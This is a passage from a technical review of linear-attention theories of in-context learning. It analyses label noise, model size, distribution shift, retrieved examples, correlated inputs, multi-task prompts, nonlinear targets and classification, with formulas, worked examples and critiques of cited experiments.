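The same classifier can memorise wrong labels. If the query repeats a context input x_k, that example contributes its label times |x_k|²/M to the prediction when Γ is close to a multiple of the identity. When d is much larger than M and the clusters aren't too far apart, this term outweighs all the others, and the layer returns the label in the prompt even if it is flipped. A new query is nearly orthogonal to each individual context input, so the memorised errors barely affect it. Frei and Vardi call this benign overfitting in-context. The layer needs no extra capacity to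 memorise the labels, because memorisation results from averaging label times input in high dimension.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) finds the same behaviour in experiments. With 20% of the context labels flipped, the model reproduced the flipped labels and still reached 100% accuracy on clean queries. This pattern, called benign overfitting, also occurred with 40% flipped. But when the noise also affected query labels, high dimension could make the model fail. In one configuration with 20% noise, accuracy on new queries stayed near 50%.

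### Model size and sensitivity to noise

Earlier experiments suggested that larger language models react more strongly to wrong labels in the prompt. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation based on linear attention. They represent model size by the rank r of the weight matrix, which limits the number of input directions the layer can use. For noise-free pretraining, they show that the best matrix of rank r keeps the r directions with the largest input variance, with the same weights γ_j as in the full Γ*, and gives the other directions zero weight. These are the truncated predictors that appeared as plateaus during training. Leaving out direction j raises the pretraining loss by γ_jλ_j² (in the units used here), which increases with λ_j, so dropping the directions with the smallest variance raises the loss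 least.

Now fix a task β with components β_j along the eigenvectors, and let S = Σλ_jβ_j² be its signal variance. On prompts with M examples and label noise σ², the error is

$$\sum_{j>r}\lambda_j\beta_j^2+\sum_{j\le r}\lambda_j\beta_j^2(1-\gamma_j\lambda_j)^2+\frac1M\sum_{j\le r}\gamma_j^2\lambda_j^3\beta_j^2+\frac{S+\sigma^2}{M}\sum_{j\le r}(\gamma_j\lambda_j)^2.$$

A larger rank reduces the first sum, which is the signal that the model misses. It increases the last term, because every additional direction lets in more fluctuations. If the task depends only on the strongest r directions, there is no more signal to gain, and raising the rank from r to r′ simply adds

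$$\frac{S+\sigma^2}{M}\sum_{j=r+1}^{r'}(\gamma_j\lambda_j)^2.$$

When the training prompts are very long, each γ_jλ_j is close to 1, and raising the rank from r to r′ increases the error by about (r′ − r)(S + σ²)/M. For a task in five directions with S = σ² = 1 and M = 16, the error is 0.69 at rank 5 and 2.56 at rank 20. The larger model also does worse with clean labels, where the errors are 0.38 at rank 5 and 1.31 at rank 20.

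Shi and colleagues conclude that the gap requires noise both in pretraining and at test. They use "pretraining noise" to mean variation in the inputs along directions that don't matter for the test task; the pretraining labels in this model are exact. Without that variation, the larger model would have nothing extra to learn. Noise at test can be either label noise or what they call input noise, which is the input-sampling error of earlier sections. A finite prompt always has input noise, so the gap can occur even when every label is correct.

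The result also depends on the test task. Averaged over the tasks used in pretraining, an additional direction raises the error only if its weight γ_j is more than twice the weight that would suit the test prompt, the same factor as in the comparison with predicting zero. This happens only when the test prompts are considerably shorter or noisier than the training prompts. In the example with five directions, shortening the training prompts to 16 examples would cut the gap from 1.88 to about 0.35 if all 20 directions had nearly equal variance, because the layer would shrink its predictions enough for such short prompts.

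A second theorem extends the argument to a nonlinear model. Each label is the product of two features with values ±1, and the model combines several linear attention heads through ReLU functions, which replace negative values with zero. A small model with 2(ν₁ + 1) heads can handle tasks built from 2^{ν₁} important features, while a large one with 2(ν₂ + 1) heads covers all 2^{ν₂} features. On tasks that both can solve, the expected squared size of the noise in the small model is (ν₁ + 1)/(ν₂ + 1) times that in the large one. With two important features out of eight, this ratio is one half.

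To test the explanation, Shi and colleagues gave Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 16 labelled examples from each of five binary classification datasets and flipped a growing share of the labels. The larger models were more accurate when no labels were flipped, but their accuracy fell steeply as the share of flipped labels grew, while the smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat. A separate comparison used 100 prompts with an irrelevant sentence inserted. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the relevant sentence, while the 70B model attended to both.

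This is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. Flipped labels are not the mean-zero noise in the theorem, and the experiment scores answers against the original labels. When all 16 labels are flipped, a model that learns the task from its prompt should give the flipped answer and be marked wrong, while a model that ignores the labels and relies on its pretraining looks robust. The larger models' accuracy may therefore fall more steeply because they learn more from the examples, and the paper notes that they override their pretrained biases more readily.

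A later test suggests the opposite. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, flipped labels in prompts for 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters and measured the largest share of labels that could be flipped while accuracy stayed above 70%. On prompts with eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 with 1.5 billion and 0.59 with 3 billion. But the paper describes flipping at most half of the labels, so the values above 0.5 are outside its stated range. The 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse than the 3-billion one on prompts with four examples.

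The two results may be compatible because Shi and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls, while the later paper measures what share of labels can be flipped before accuracy drops below a fixed threshold. A model that starts with higher accuracy can lose it faster and still tolerate more flips. Across the 21 models, the tolerated share had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on clean prompts, and it is near zero by construction for a model that starts below 70%.

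The theory in *Bigger Is Safer* doesn't settle the matter either. It predicts that tolerance to shifts in the task distribution grows with the square root of the attention head's dimension, but the derivation assumes that a trained linear attention layer performs ridge regression exactly. A layer with a fixed Γ can't do this, and in the exact risk formula, increasing the head dimension above d has no effect.

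*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) finds that adding irrelevant text to the prompt changes benchmark accuracy by at most 0.9% for GPT-5.5 and 2.1% for GPT-5.4. The models are still sensitive to the added text, since some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but these changes largely cancel in the average.

### Noise that varies between prompts

If some prompts are clean and others noisy, a single linear attention layer must use the same γ for all of them. Its risk is linear in the noise variance, so the best γ depends only on the average variance across prompts. Suppose half of the prompts have σ² = 0 and half have σ² = 100, with d = 20 and N = M = 40. The layer learns γ = 0.36 and has errors of 9.55 on the clean prompts and 16.04 on the noisy ones. A separate layer for each noise level would have errors of 6.89 on the clean prompts and 15.03 on the noisy ones.

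Deeper linear transformers can adjust to each prompt. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, identify two ways in which they can do this without a softmax. One is to rescale the labels by a factor that depends on their size:

$$y_i\;\leftarrow\;\Big(1-\omega\sum_k y_k^2\Big)y_i,\qquad \omega>0.$$

Noisy labels have a larger sum of squares, so the layer shrinks them more. A single layer also has access to this sum, but the sum can't multiply the useful estimate until a second layer. The other mechanism changes the inputs in one layer so that the next takes a gradient step of size proportional to 1 − ω′Σr_i², with another positive constant ω′. Here r_i are the residuals of the least squares fit, and a noisy prompt gets a smaller step, much as if gradient descent had stopped early. (This second result is an approximation for small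 changes to the inputs.)

Two layers are enough to match the best ridge regression in the limit of infinitely many examples with two possible noise levels, but they were not enough in experiments. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained models with one to seven layers on prompts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions, drawing σ uniformly between zero and a maximum that they varied up to 7. When the maximum was 5, two-layer models behaved as if every prompt had the same intermediate noise level, while models with three or more layers adapted across the range. One possible reason is that the sum of squared labels mixes noise with signal. In 10 dimensions, the squared length of the task vector, |β|², has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so large labels may come from a large task vector rather than from noise. Residuals separate noise from signal, but computing them takes more layers.

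When the maximum σ was 4 or more, four-layer models did better than ridge regression that used a noise level estimated from each prompt's residuals. With five or more layers, the models matched or beat a version of that method with two more tuned parameters. A restricted model called GD++, which updates inputs and labels but lacks both adaptive mechanisms, did poorly at every depth. Its errors resembled those of ridge regression with one constant penalty, so depth alone is not enough for good performance.

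The models did not always adapt to unfamiliar noise levels. When training used only σ = 1 and σ = 3, models with full weight matrices had lower errors at those levels than those with diagonal matrices, but higher errors at levels absent from training. For transformers more generally, *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves a pretraining guarantee for regression with mixed noise levels, in which the transformer selects a suitable algorithm for each prompt.

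## Retrieved examples and other changes in the inputs

So far, the inputs in test prompts have followed the training distribution. The trained layer depends heavily on this because its matrix Γ approximates the inverse of the training covariance H. If the test inputs have a different covariance H′ (covariate shift), the prediction on a long prompt tends to x^⊤ΓH′β, and Γ no longer cancels the covariance.

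Zhang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from a change in the query alone. Changing only the query does little harm on long prompts. ΓS is close to the identity there, so the prediction is close to x^⊤β whatever distribution x comes from. On a short prompt, an unusual query can still lead to a poor prediction. For example, if Γ = γI and the query is orthogonal to every context input, the layer predicts zero. The transformers that Garg and colleagues trained also predicted zero for such queries.

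### Larger, rotated and off-centre inputs

Suppose that all test inputs, including the query, are c times as large as in training. Each label grows by a factor of c along with its input, so the average of label times input grows by c². The correct coefficients haven't changed, but the layer's estimate of them is now c² times as large. For H = I and ψ² = 1, the excess risk as a fraction of the signal variance c²d is

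$$1-2\gamma c^2+\gamma^2c^4\Big(1+\frac{d+1}{M}\Big)+\frac{\gamma^2c^2\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The table gives this fraction for d = 20, N = 40 and clean labels. Always predicting zero scores 1.

| Scale c | M = 40 | Infinitely long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 24.0 |

With M = N and clean labels, the layer does worse than predicting zero once c² exceeds 2, when inputs are more than 41% larger than in training. On very long prompts, slightly larger inputs reduce the error because they cancel the shrinkage from training. At c = 1.23, the error on an infinitely long prompt is zero. Least squares gives the right answer at every scale, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer runs a different algorithm even where the two methods' predictions are similar.

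A shift in orientation can do damage without any change in total variance. Take the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances 1 and 2, and swap them at test. A layer with Γ = H⁻¹ on an infinitely long prompt then has a slope of 2 in the first direction and ½ in the second, and its error is 75% of the signal variance. Bordelon and colleagues give the corresponding error for a stack of L layers trained on a fixed covariance:

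$$\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big((I-H^{-1}H')^L\big)^\top H'\,(I-H^{-1}H')^L\Big]\qquad(\psi^2=1,\ M\to\infty).$$

For inputs scaled by c, the error after L layers is (1 − c²)^{2L} times the signal variance. More layers reduce the error when c² is below 2 and greatly increase it when c² is above 2. In the swapped example, the slope of 2 is exactly at this boundary, so the error is at least two thirds of the signal variance at any depth.

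Shifting the mean of the inputs away from zero increases the error even more. If H = I and the test inputs have mean μ, then S tends to I + μμ^⊤, and a layer with γ = 1 adds the unwanted term (x·μ)(μ·β) to its prediction. With d = 20, a mean of 0.5 in every coordinate makes the error six times the signal variance, even on an infinitely long prompt. Centring the inputs prevents this, as *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) notes, but it can't correct a changed covariance.

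### Training on many covariances

An obvious remedy is to vary the covariance during training. Zhang and colleagues analyse this for diagonal covariances whose entries are random and independent, with a new draw for every prompt. Gradient flow from a suitable start still reaches the global minimum, which is now

$$\Gamma=\mathbb E[H^2]\;\Big(\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{N+1}{N}H+\frac{\operatorname{tr}H}{N}I\Big)H^2\Big]\Big)^{-1}.$$

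For long training prompts, this gives each coordinate the weight E[λ²]/E[λ³], where λ is that coordinate's random variance. If λ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the weight is 2/6, or one third. On a new prompt, the layer multiplies the correct coefficient by λ/3, which averages one third for a fixed query. The coefficient is correct only when λ = 3, and λ is below 3 for 95% of coordinates.

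Varied training still reduces the error on these prompts. The remaining error is one third of the signal variance, compared with three times the signal variance for a layer trained only on H = I.

Bordelon and colleagues train on randomly rotated covariances to encourage a general algorithm, which leads to a similar compromise. For variances 1 and 2 in a random orientation, the best single layer on long prompts uses Γ = (5/9)I and has an error of 7.4% of the signal variance in every orientation. The layer specialised to one orientation had an error of 0% in that orientation and 75% when the two variances were swapped. Adding a second layer with the same weights as the first, and retuning those shared weights for two layers, cuts the error to 0.9%.

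Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style transformers on inputs with d = 20, using prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. Models trained only on H = I worked on test prompts with random exponential variances, where a single linear layer fails, but they failed when those variances were 4 or 9 times as large. Training on random variances made the models more accurate on high-variance prompts, but they still didn't match least squares at a factor of 9.

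### The exact error with retrieved examples

Retrieval-augmented generation deliberately changes the inputs by searching a collection for texts similar to the user's question and adding them to the prompt. Guo and colleagues model this by adding k retrieved examples to M ordinary ones (k is not the number of pretraining tasks here). As before, each retrieved input is the query plus a Gaussian offset r_i, here with variance δ² in each coordinate. Its label follows the same task β, with noise of variance σ_r².

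The layer is the one from pretraining on ordinary prompts. It has never seen a retrieved example and averages all M + k examples with equal weight. Guo and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact error for any Γ and H = I. For Γ = γI and w = γ/(M + k), it becomes

$$\boxed{\;\begin{aligned}&|\beta|^2\Big\{1-2w(M+kA)+w^2\big[M(M+d+1)+2MkA+k^2B+kC\big]\Big\}\\&\quad+\;w^2d\,\big[M\sigma^2+kA\,\sigma_r^2\big]\end{aligned}\;}$$

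with the three numbers

$$A=d+2+\delta^2,\quad B=(d+2)(d+4)+2(d+2)\delta^2+\delta^4,\quad C=(d+2)(d+3)\delta^2+(d+1)\delta^4.$$

The first line is bias in the fixed-input convention, and the second is the contribution of label noise. The product (d + 2)(d + 4) is the sixth moment of the query. In both lines, a retrieved example counts for about d + 2 times as much as an ordinary one.

### Overshoot from correct examples

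We can isolate the cause of the harm by setting the offset and all label noise to zero. Every retrieved example is then an exact copy of the query with its correct answer, which is the best result a search could return. The next table gives the error per unit of |β|² for d = 20, M = 40 and γ = 40/61, the weight that results from training on clean prompts of 40 examples. The slope is the average ratio of the prediction to the correct answer for a query of typical length, |x|² = 20.

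| Copies of the query k | Slope | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 6.71 |
| unlimited | 13.1 | 199 |

The first copy of the correct answer helps because it happens to compensate for the shrinkage from training. The second copy undoes the gain, and with five copies the layer does worse than always predicting zero.

A copy of the query contributes its label times |x|², as in the classifier that memorises its prompt. That factor is about 20 here, so a copy adds 20 times the correct answer to the sum. For an ordinary example, the factor is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is √d. Γ can't correct for this, because pretraining set it for inputs that are independent of the query. As with a shifted mean, S acquires a large component in one direction, in this case the direction of the query.

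Label noise adds almost nothing to the error. With |β|² = 20 and noise of variance 1 in the retrieved labels, the noise in five copies adds 0.02 to an error of 1.82. An ordinary example, by contrast, increases the error only if its label has more noise than signal. With clean labels, least squares would answer correctly from a single copy, because it fits such labels exactly and the copy's label is the answer.

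Moving the retrieved inputs away from the query doesn't remove the overshoot. With δ² = 1, so that the offset is as large as the query, five clean retrieved examples give an error of 2.56, while five additional ordinary examples would have reduced the error to 0.32. The overshoot persists in this model because a retrieved input x + r has an average inner product of |x|² with the query x, however large δ is, whereas for an ordinary input this average is zero.

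### The best number of retrieved examples

Guo and colleagues derive two consequences for small offsets. Their first proposition bounds the two parts of the error by

$$|\beta|^2\Big[\frac dM+d^2\Big(\frac{k}{M+k}\Big)^2\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dM\sigma^2+d^2k\,\sigma_r^2}{(M+k)^2},$$

up to constant factors. If k grows while M stays fixed, the second part falls as 1/k but the first tends to a constant of order d²|β|². The paper calls this an intrinsic ceiling, meaning that retrieval can't bring the error to zero as ordinary examples can. If half of an extremely long prompt consists of copies, for instance, the error for d = 20 is 121|β|². Keeping k fixed while M grows removes the problem.

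The second proposition concerns the best k, which is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d|\beta|^2+\sigma^2-d\sigma_r^2}{d|\beta|^2}.$$

When the noise is weak, this is a constant of order one that does not grow with M. The exact formula gives a sharper answer for clean copies and long prompts, with a minimum near

$$k^*=\frac{(d+1)(d+2)}{d^2+4d+5},$$

which is 0.95 for d = 20. One copy is thus about right for every long prompt. The gain over k = 0 falls as 1/M². It is 0.12 at M = 40 but only 0.0025 at M = 400, because a longer training prompt leaves less shrinkage for the copy to cancel.

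### Offsets and noise that grow with rank

Search results usually get worse further down the list. Guo and colleagues model this by making the offset variance of the i-th result proportional to i^q. They consider two kinds of label noise, and in their second theorem the noise variance is proportional to the offset variance. The noise part of the error is then of order k^(2q−1), so as k increases, it vanishes if q is below ½ and grows if q is above ½.

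The third theorem assumes that each retrieved label has either small or large noise, and that small noise becomes less likely with distance. Because the noise variance is bounded, its contribution to the error grows only when q exceeds 1. The bias is the same in both theorems and grows as k^(2q) for every positive q, so less noisy labels for the most distant examples wouldn't stop the error from growing.

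The error grows with k in large part because of how the model represents distance. The squared length of the i-th retrieved input is |x|² plus about d times the offset variance, so distant results are longer than any input from training, and the layer fails on them as it fails on rescaled inputs. Real search results don't normally get longer as they get less relevant, so this growth is weaker evidence about retrieval than the ceiling for close copies, which arises without large inputs.

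Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, compare two estimators under the same growing offsets. One is linear attention with Γ = I, which they don't train. The other is least squares. The attention layer's bias grows as k^(2q) even if every retrieved example belongs to the right task, while the error of least squares from label noise is approximately

$$\frac{d\sigma^2(q+1)^2}{2q+1}\cdot\frac1k.$$

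Simulations with d = 20, 50 ordinary examples and q = 0.5, 1 and 2 show the same contrast. Lad and Hao attribute the failure to averaging with fixed, equal weights rather than to noisy retrieval, which agrees with the clean-copy calculation. In their simulations, weighting the examples by reliability restored stability. But the assumptions favor least squares. Distant inputs grow at the same rate as their label noise, so a distant label has as high a signal-to-noise ratio as a near one, and least squares can make full use of it.

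### A layer trained for retrieval

Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about retrieval. Two things differ in their set-up. They train the layer on prompts of retrieved examples, and each retrieved input is

$$x_i=\alpha x+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,z_i,$$

with z_i standard Gaussian. (α is now a correlation, not the ratio N/d.) These inputs have the same covariance as ordinary ones, and at α = 0 they are ordinary. Li and colleagues show that retrieval multiplies the effective number of examples by α²d + 1.

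The exact error shows how far this factor can be trusted. With clean labels and M retrieved examples, a layer Γ = γI has the error, per unit of |β|²,

$$1-2\gamma A+\gamma^2\,\frac{B+(M-1)C}{M},$$

where now

$$\begin{aligned}A&=1+\alpha^2(d+1),\qquad B=(d+2)\big[1+\alpha^2(d+3)\big],\\ C&=\alpha^4(d+2)(d+4)+2\alpha^2(1-\alpha^2)(d+2)+(1-\alpha^2)^2.\end{aligned}$$

The next table compares layers trained for the prompts they receive. It uses d = 20 and α² = 0.2, so the factor is 5.

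| Examples M | Ordinary | Retrieved | Ordinary, 5M examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

The factor is accurate for short prompts, where ten retrieved examples give the same error as fifty ordinary ones. For long prompts, it overstates the benefit of retrieval. Even the trained layer retains an error of 0.06, because its slope depends on |x|² and the length of the query varies. Beyond 269 examples, ordinary examples give a lower error than retrieved ones. The benefit of retrieval is therefore limited here too, and the limit is far lower than in Guo and colleagues' analysis.

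Most of the disagreement between the two papers comes from training. At M = 40, the layer trained on prompts with retrieved examples uses γ = 0.17 and has an error of 0.13. The layer trained on ordinary prompts uses γ = 0.66 and has an error of 7.6 on the same retrieved examples. Retraining also helps when the prompt includes exact copies. With 40 ordinary examples and five copies, the best weight reduces the error from 1.82 to 0.08.

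### Question answering with retrieved text

Guo and colleagues tested retrieval with ATLAS and RAVEN, two language models designed to read retrieved passages. They used trivia-style questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and searched Wikipedia snapshots from December 2018 and December 2021. They kept a random 10% of each search index to fit their hardware. For each setting, they measured exact-match accuracy on 1,000 random test questions, counting an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer.

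One comparison used prompts of 4 to 40 items, half of them solved examples retrieved from the training questions and half Wikipedia passages. For both models and both sets of questions, these prompts gave higher accuracy than the same number of examples chosen without retrieval.

The researchers then tested the two kinds of retrieved text separately. With retrieved examples alone, accuracy rose steeply and later fell. The researchers put the useful range at up to about 20 examples for Natural Questions and 10 for TriviaQA. With passages alone, accuracy rose more slowly but kept rising. In prompts of 10, 16 or 22 items that mixed the two, accuracy was highest when examples made up an intermediate share of the items.

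The rise and fall probably has a different cause from the similar pattern in the theory. In the linear layer, the harm comes from inputs that are too closely aligned with the query, and it begins with the second copy. In the experiments, the closest results helped, and accuracy fell only after less similar examples were added to the prompt. The paper's explanation is that the later examples are irrelevant or conflicting, because the pool of training questions is much smaller than Wikipedia. If alignment with the query were the problem, passages selected for their similarity to it should also have done harm.

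The architecture also makes overshoot less likely. Softmax weights sum to one, so several copies of the same label can't add up to a multiple of it. A language model's answer is also text, which can't be scaled up like a number, so repeating "Paris" five times in the prompt can't make the answer five times too large.

The importance of training may carry over from the linear layer to retrieval-augmented models. ATLAS and RAVEN are built to use passages, which could explain why more passages kept helping, but the size of the pool explains this equally well, and the experiments don't separate the two. One could test for overshoot by repeating a correct retrieved example several times. This should make a model worse if it fails the way the linear layer does, but not if irrelevant text is the problem.

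### Correlated inputs

Consecutive inputs in real text often resemble one another, whether or not they resemble the query. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) study prompts in which the inputs at positions a and b have correlation K_ab in every coordinate and the query is independent of them. They find that such a prompt works as well as a shorter one with independent inputs.

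This follows from the second moment of S. In a sum over pairs of inputs, Isserlis' theorem gives an extra K_ab² for each pair, so that

$$\mathbb E[S^2]=\Big(1+\frac{(d+1)\,k_2}{M}\Big)I,\qquad k_2=\frac1M\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2.$$

For independent inputs k₂ = 1, and any correlation makes it larger. The label noise is still independent from one example to the next, so its term σ²/M doesn't change. Setting the total fluctuation equal to that of an independent prompt gives the effective length

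$$\boxed{\;M_{\rm eff}=\frac{d+1+\sigma^2}{(d+1)\,k_2+\sigma^2}\,M\;}$$

With ρ = σ²/d and large d, this is the paper's formula, M(1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ). It holds for every fixed γ, so it applies whether the layer was trained on independent or correlated inputs.

Suppose the correlation decays as exp(−|a − b|/5), so that neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.82 and k₂ is about 5. With d = 20 and σ² = 1, a prompt of 400 examples is equivalent to only 82 independent ones, and the best achievable error rises from 5% to 21% of the signal variance. With σ² = 100, the same prompt is equivalent to about 235 independent examples, because noise accounts for more of the error and the correlations don't affect how well noise averages out. The theory requires the range of the correlations to be short compared with the prompt. If the range grows with the context length, the effective length no longer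 grows in proportion to d, and the high-dimensional averages behind the theory can fail.

When the query is also correlated with the context, models trained on such prompts have lower error. The model of retrieval in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* is a case of this, with every example equally close to the query. In Letey and colleagues' experiments, the gain was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention. They suggest that softmax attention can give more weight to the examples most relevant to the query, while the linear layer uses one average over all of them.

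### Prompts with several tasks

A prompt can also contain examples from different tasks, as when a long conversation moves from one subject to another. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analyse prompts made of successive blocks, each with M examples of its own task and a query. Their linear attention layer has a causal mask, so a query in block t can use blocks 1 to t but no later ones. The layer averages everything it can see with equal weight. For H = I and long training prompts, the error on a query of task t is approximately

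$$\Big|\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^t\beta_s-\beta_t\Big|^2+\frac{(d+1)M}{t^2(M+1)^2}\sum_{s=1}^t|\beta_s|^2.$$

The first term is a bias from mixing the tasks and the second is error from sampling the inputs, so longer blocks reduce only the second. For t independent tasks, the bias averages (t − 1)/t of the signal variance, which is half for two tasks and 80% for five.

An earlier task can nevertheless help if it is similar enough. Suppose two task vectors of equal length form an angle θ. The first block then adds a bias of (1 − cos θ)/2 but halves the sampling error, so it is useful when

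$$1-\cos\theta<\frac{d+1}{M}.$$

For d = 20, the angle must be below 62° when blocks have 40 examples and below 19° when they have 400. The more examples a task has, the more similar another task must be for its examples to be worth including. Least squares doesn't avoid this bias. Lad and Hao find that when a system includes data from the wrong task, the error of least squares is at least the squared share of that data times the squared distance between the task vectors.

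Li and colleagues also measure what they call forgetting by repeating task t's query at the end of the whole prompt and comparing the new prediction with the one made right after the task's block. For two tasks and long blocks, the mean squared change is |β₁ − β₂|²/4. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that later tasks cause more forgetting when they resemble the earlier one. In the paper's own formula, the terms that link earlier and later tasks have negative coefficients, so similarity reduces the change, and two identical tasks leave the prediction unchanged. The measure also counts a change as forgetting even when it makes the prediction more accurate.

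In experiments with a 12-layer GPT-2 model, a longer context always reduced the error on the first task. On later tasks the error rose until about three examples per task, then fell. The fall suggests that the transformer learned to separate the tasks to some degree, which a layer with equal weights can't do. On sparse regression, though, the normalised error for the fifth task climbed to 0.99 at 19 examples per task.

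The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, examples of sentiment classification followed by an equal number of news-topic classification. They tested topic classification right after the second block and returned to sentiment at the end. The baseline is the accuracy with examples from only one task.

| Examples per task | Topics: baseline | Topics: after sentiment | Sentiment: baseline | Sentiment: at the end |
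|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.736 | 0.580 | 0.934 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.938 | 0.468 |
| 5 | 0.716 | 0.670 | 0.948 | 0.496 |
| 19 | 0.668 | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.536 |

The loss on topics disappears with 19 examples, but sentiment accuracy stays close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two labels. The linear theory predicts neither the recovery nor the difference between the tasks. Its average after both blocks weights them equally, so each task should interfere equally with the other. The model seems instead to give more weight to the most recent task. Some of its wrong answers on sentiment may be topic labels, in which case those errors come from performing the wrong task rather than from averaging two rules.

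## How far the results carry over to other models and tasks

The exact formulas assume that labels depend linearly on the inputs, that training uses squared loss and that attention has no softmax. Real models and tasks break all three assumptions, and some conclusions carry over better than others.

### Nonlinear targets

Suppose each label is a nonlinear function f of β^⊤x, scaled so that β^⊤x is close to a standard Gaussian variable g. The best linear fit to f has slope a = E[g f(g)]. The rest of f is uncorrelated with g and has mean square E[f(g)²] − a². Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, show that for large d, a linear attention layer trained on such prompts learns only the linear part. The rest acts as extra label noise, so the earlier formulas still hold after the substitution

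$$\text{signal}\to a^2,\qquad \text{noise}\to\rho+\mathbb E[f(g)^2]-a^2,$$

where ρ is the ordinary label noise on the same scale.

The nonlinear part of the labels increases the prediction error in two ways. It adds noise to the context labels, which averages out as the prompt gets longer, and it adds a component to the query's own label that the layer can't predict, so that error remains. The table shows both effects for d = 20, unlimited pretraining and no other noise. Errors are fractions of the mean squared label, and the equivalent noise is on the usual scale, where the linear signal has variance 20.

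| Function f(g) | Linear share | Equivalent noise σ² | Error, N = M = 40 | Error, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 100% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| tanh g | 93% | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| sin g | 85% | 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| max(0, g) | 50% | 20 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| sin 2g | 15% | 116 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| g² | 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The error added by nonlinearity depends on both the function and the range of its inputs. A sine is nearly straight over the typical range of g but not over twice that range. The function g² has no linear part, so neither longer prompts nor more tasks help. In that case, training without a penalty makes the layer fit noise, and with n = 2d² training prompts its error is twice that of always predicting zero.

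In simulations with d = 64 and N = 2d, the error for a sine function matched that of a linear task with more label noise, as the theory predicts. Another simulation used tanh with label noise of 0.1, for which the theory predicts a lowest possible error of 0.127 instead of 0.1.

This limit applies to the single linear layer, not to in-context learning in general. Garg and colleagues trained transformers that also learned decision trees and small neural networks from their prompts. A transformer's feedforward layers are nonlinear and can compute features of the input that linear attention then combines.

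### Classification

Classifiers usually train with logistic loss instead of squared loss. *In-context classification* analyses a linear attention layer trained this way. Each label is 1 with probability φ(bβ^⊤x) and 0 otherwise, where φ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), β has length 1, and b sets how sharply the labels depend on the input. The layer outputs a number R, called a logit, and φ(R) is its predicted probability of a 1. For H = I and large d, the paper's main result is

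$$\boxed{\;R=\gamma C\,g+Z\sqrt{\frac{d(\gamma^2+s^2)}{2M}+s^2C^2}\;}$$

Here g = β^⊤x, so the true logit is bg. Z is an independent standard Gaussian variable, and C = E[gφ(bg)]. The learned matrix enters through two numbers: γ is the average diagonal entry of Γ, and s² = ‖Γ − γI‖_F²/d measures how far Γ is from a multiple of the identity. (The paper writes a₁ for γ and a₂ for γ² + s².)

The terms correspond to calibration, context noise and parameter-estimation noise. The average of label times input tends to Cβ. Multiplying it by γ gives the signal, so γC determines whether the signal has the right size. In a finite prompt, each coordinate of the average fluctuates with variance about 1/(2M), since half of the labels are 1. These fluctuations pass through Γ and produce the first term under the root. The term s²C² comes from errors in Γ after finite pretraining, so a longer test prompt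 doesn't reduce it.

Multiplying Γ by a positive constant never changes the sign of R. The shrinkage that limits regression on long prompts therefore affects confidence in classification but not accuracy. For b = 1, C is about 0.21, so the logit has the right size on a long prompt when γ is about 4.8. Even then, the layer gives the wrong label for 33% of queries because the labels are random.

More pretraining prompts reduce s² roughly in proportion to 1/n, but this doesn't always improve calibration. In the paper's calculations, the layer could move from underconfidence to overconfidence as its error fell. In this model, longer test prompts always lower both the logistic loss and the error rate.

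With too little pretraining data, classification has a different problem from regression. If some Γ classifies every training query correctly, the loss keeps falling as Γ is scaled up, so training without a penalty has no finite solution. With completely random labels, this happens when the number of pretraining prompts n is below 2d², which is 800 for d = 20. The threshold is higher when the labels are more predictable.

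The derivation is not rigorous, but the formula closely matched simulations and the results from a linear attention layer with separately trained query, key and value matrices at d = 16. A trained softmax layer with d = 32 and b = 4 only resembled the theory. Its logits varied less than predicted, and longer prompts brought them closer to the true logits. Its loss was lower than the linear theory predicted with 5d² training prompts but higher with 20d².

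### Softmax attention on long prompts

With a softmax, context example i gets a weight proportional to exp(x_i^⊤Ax). For Gaussian inputs, weighting by this exponential shifts the mean of x_i from zero to HAx and leaves its covariance unchanged. The weighted average of the labels on an infinitely long prompt is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[y_i\,e^{x_i^\top Ax}\big]}{\mathbb E\big[e^{x_i^\top Ax}\big]}=\beta^\top HAx.$$

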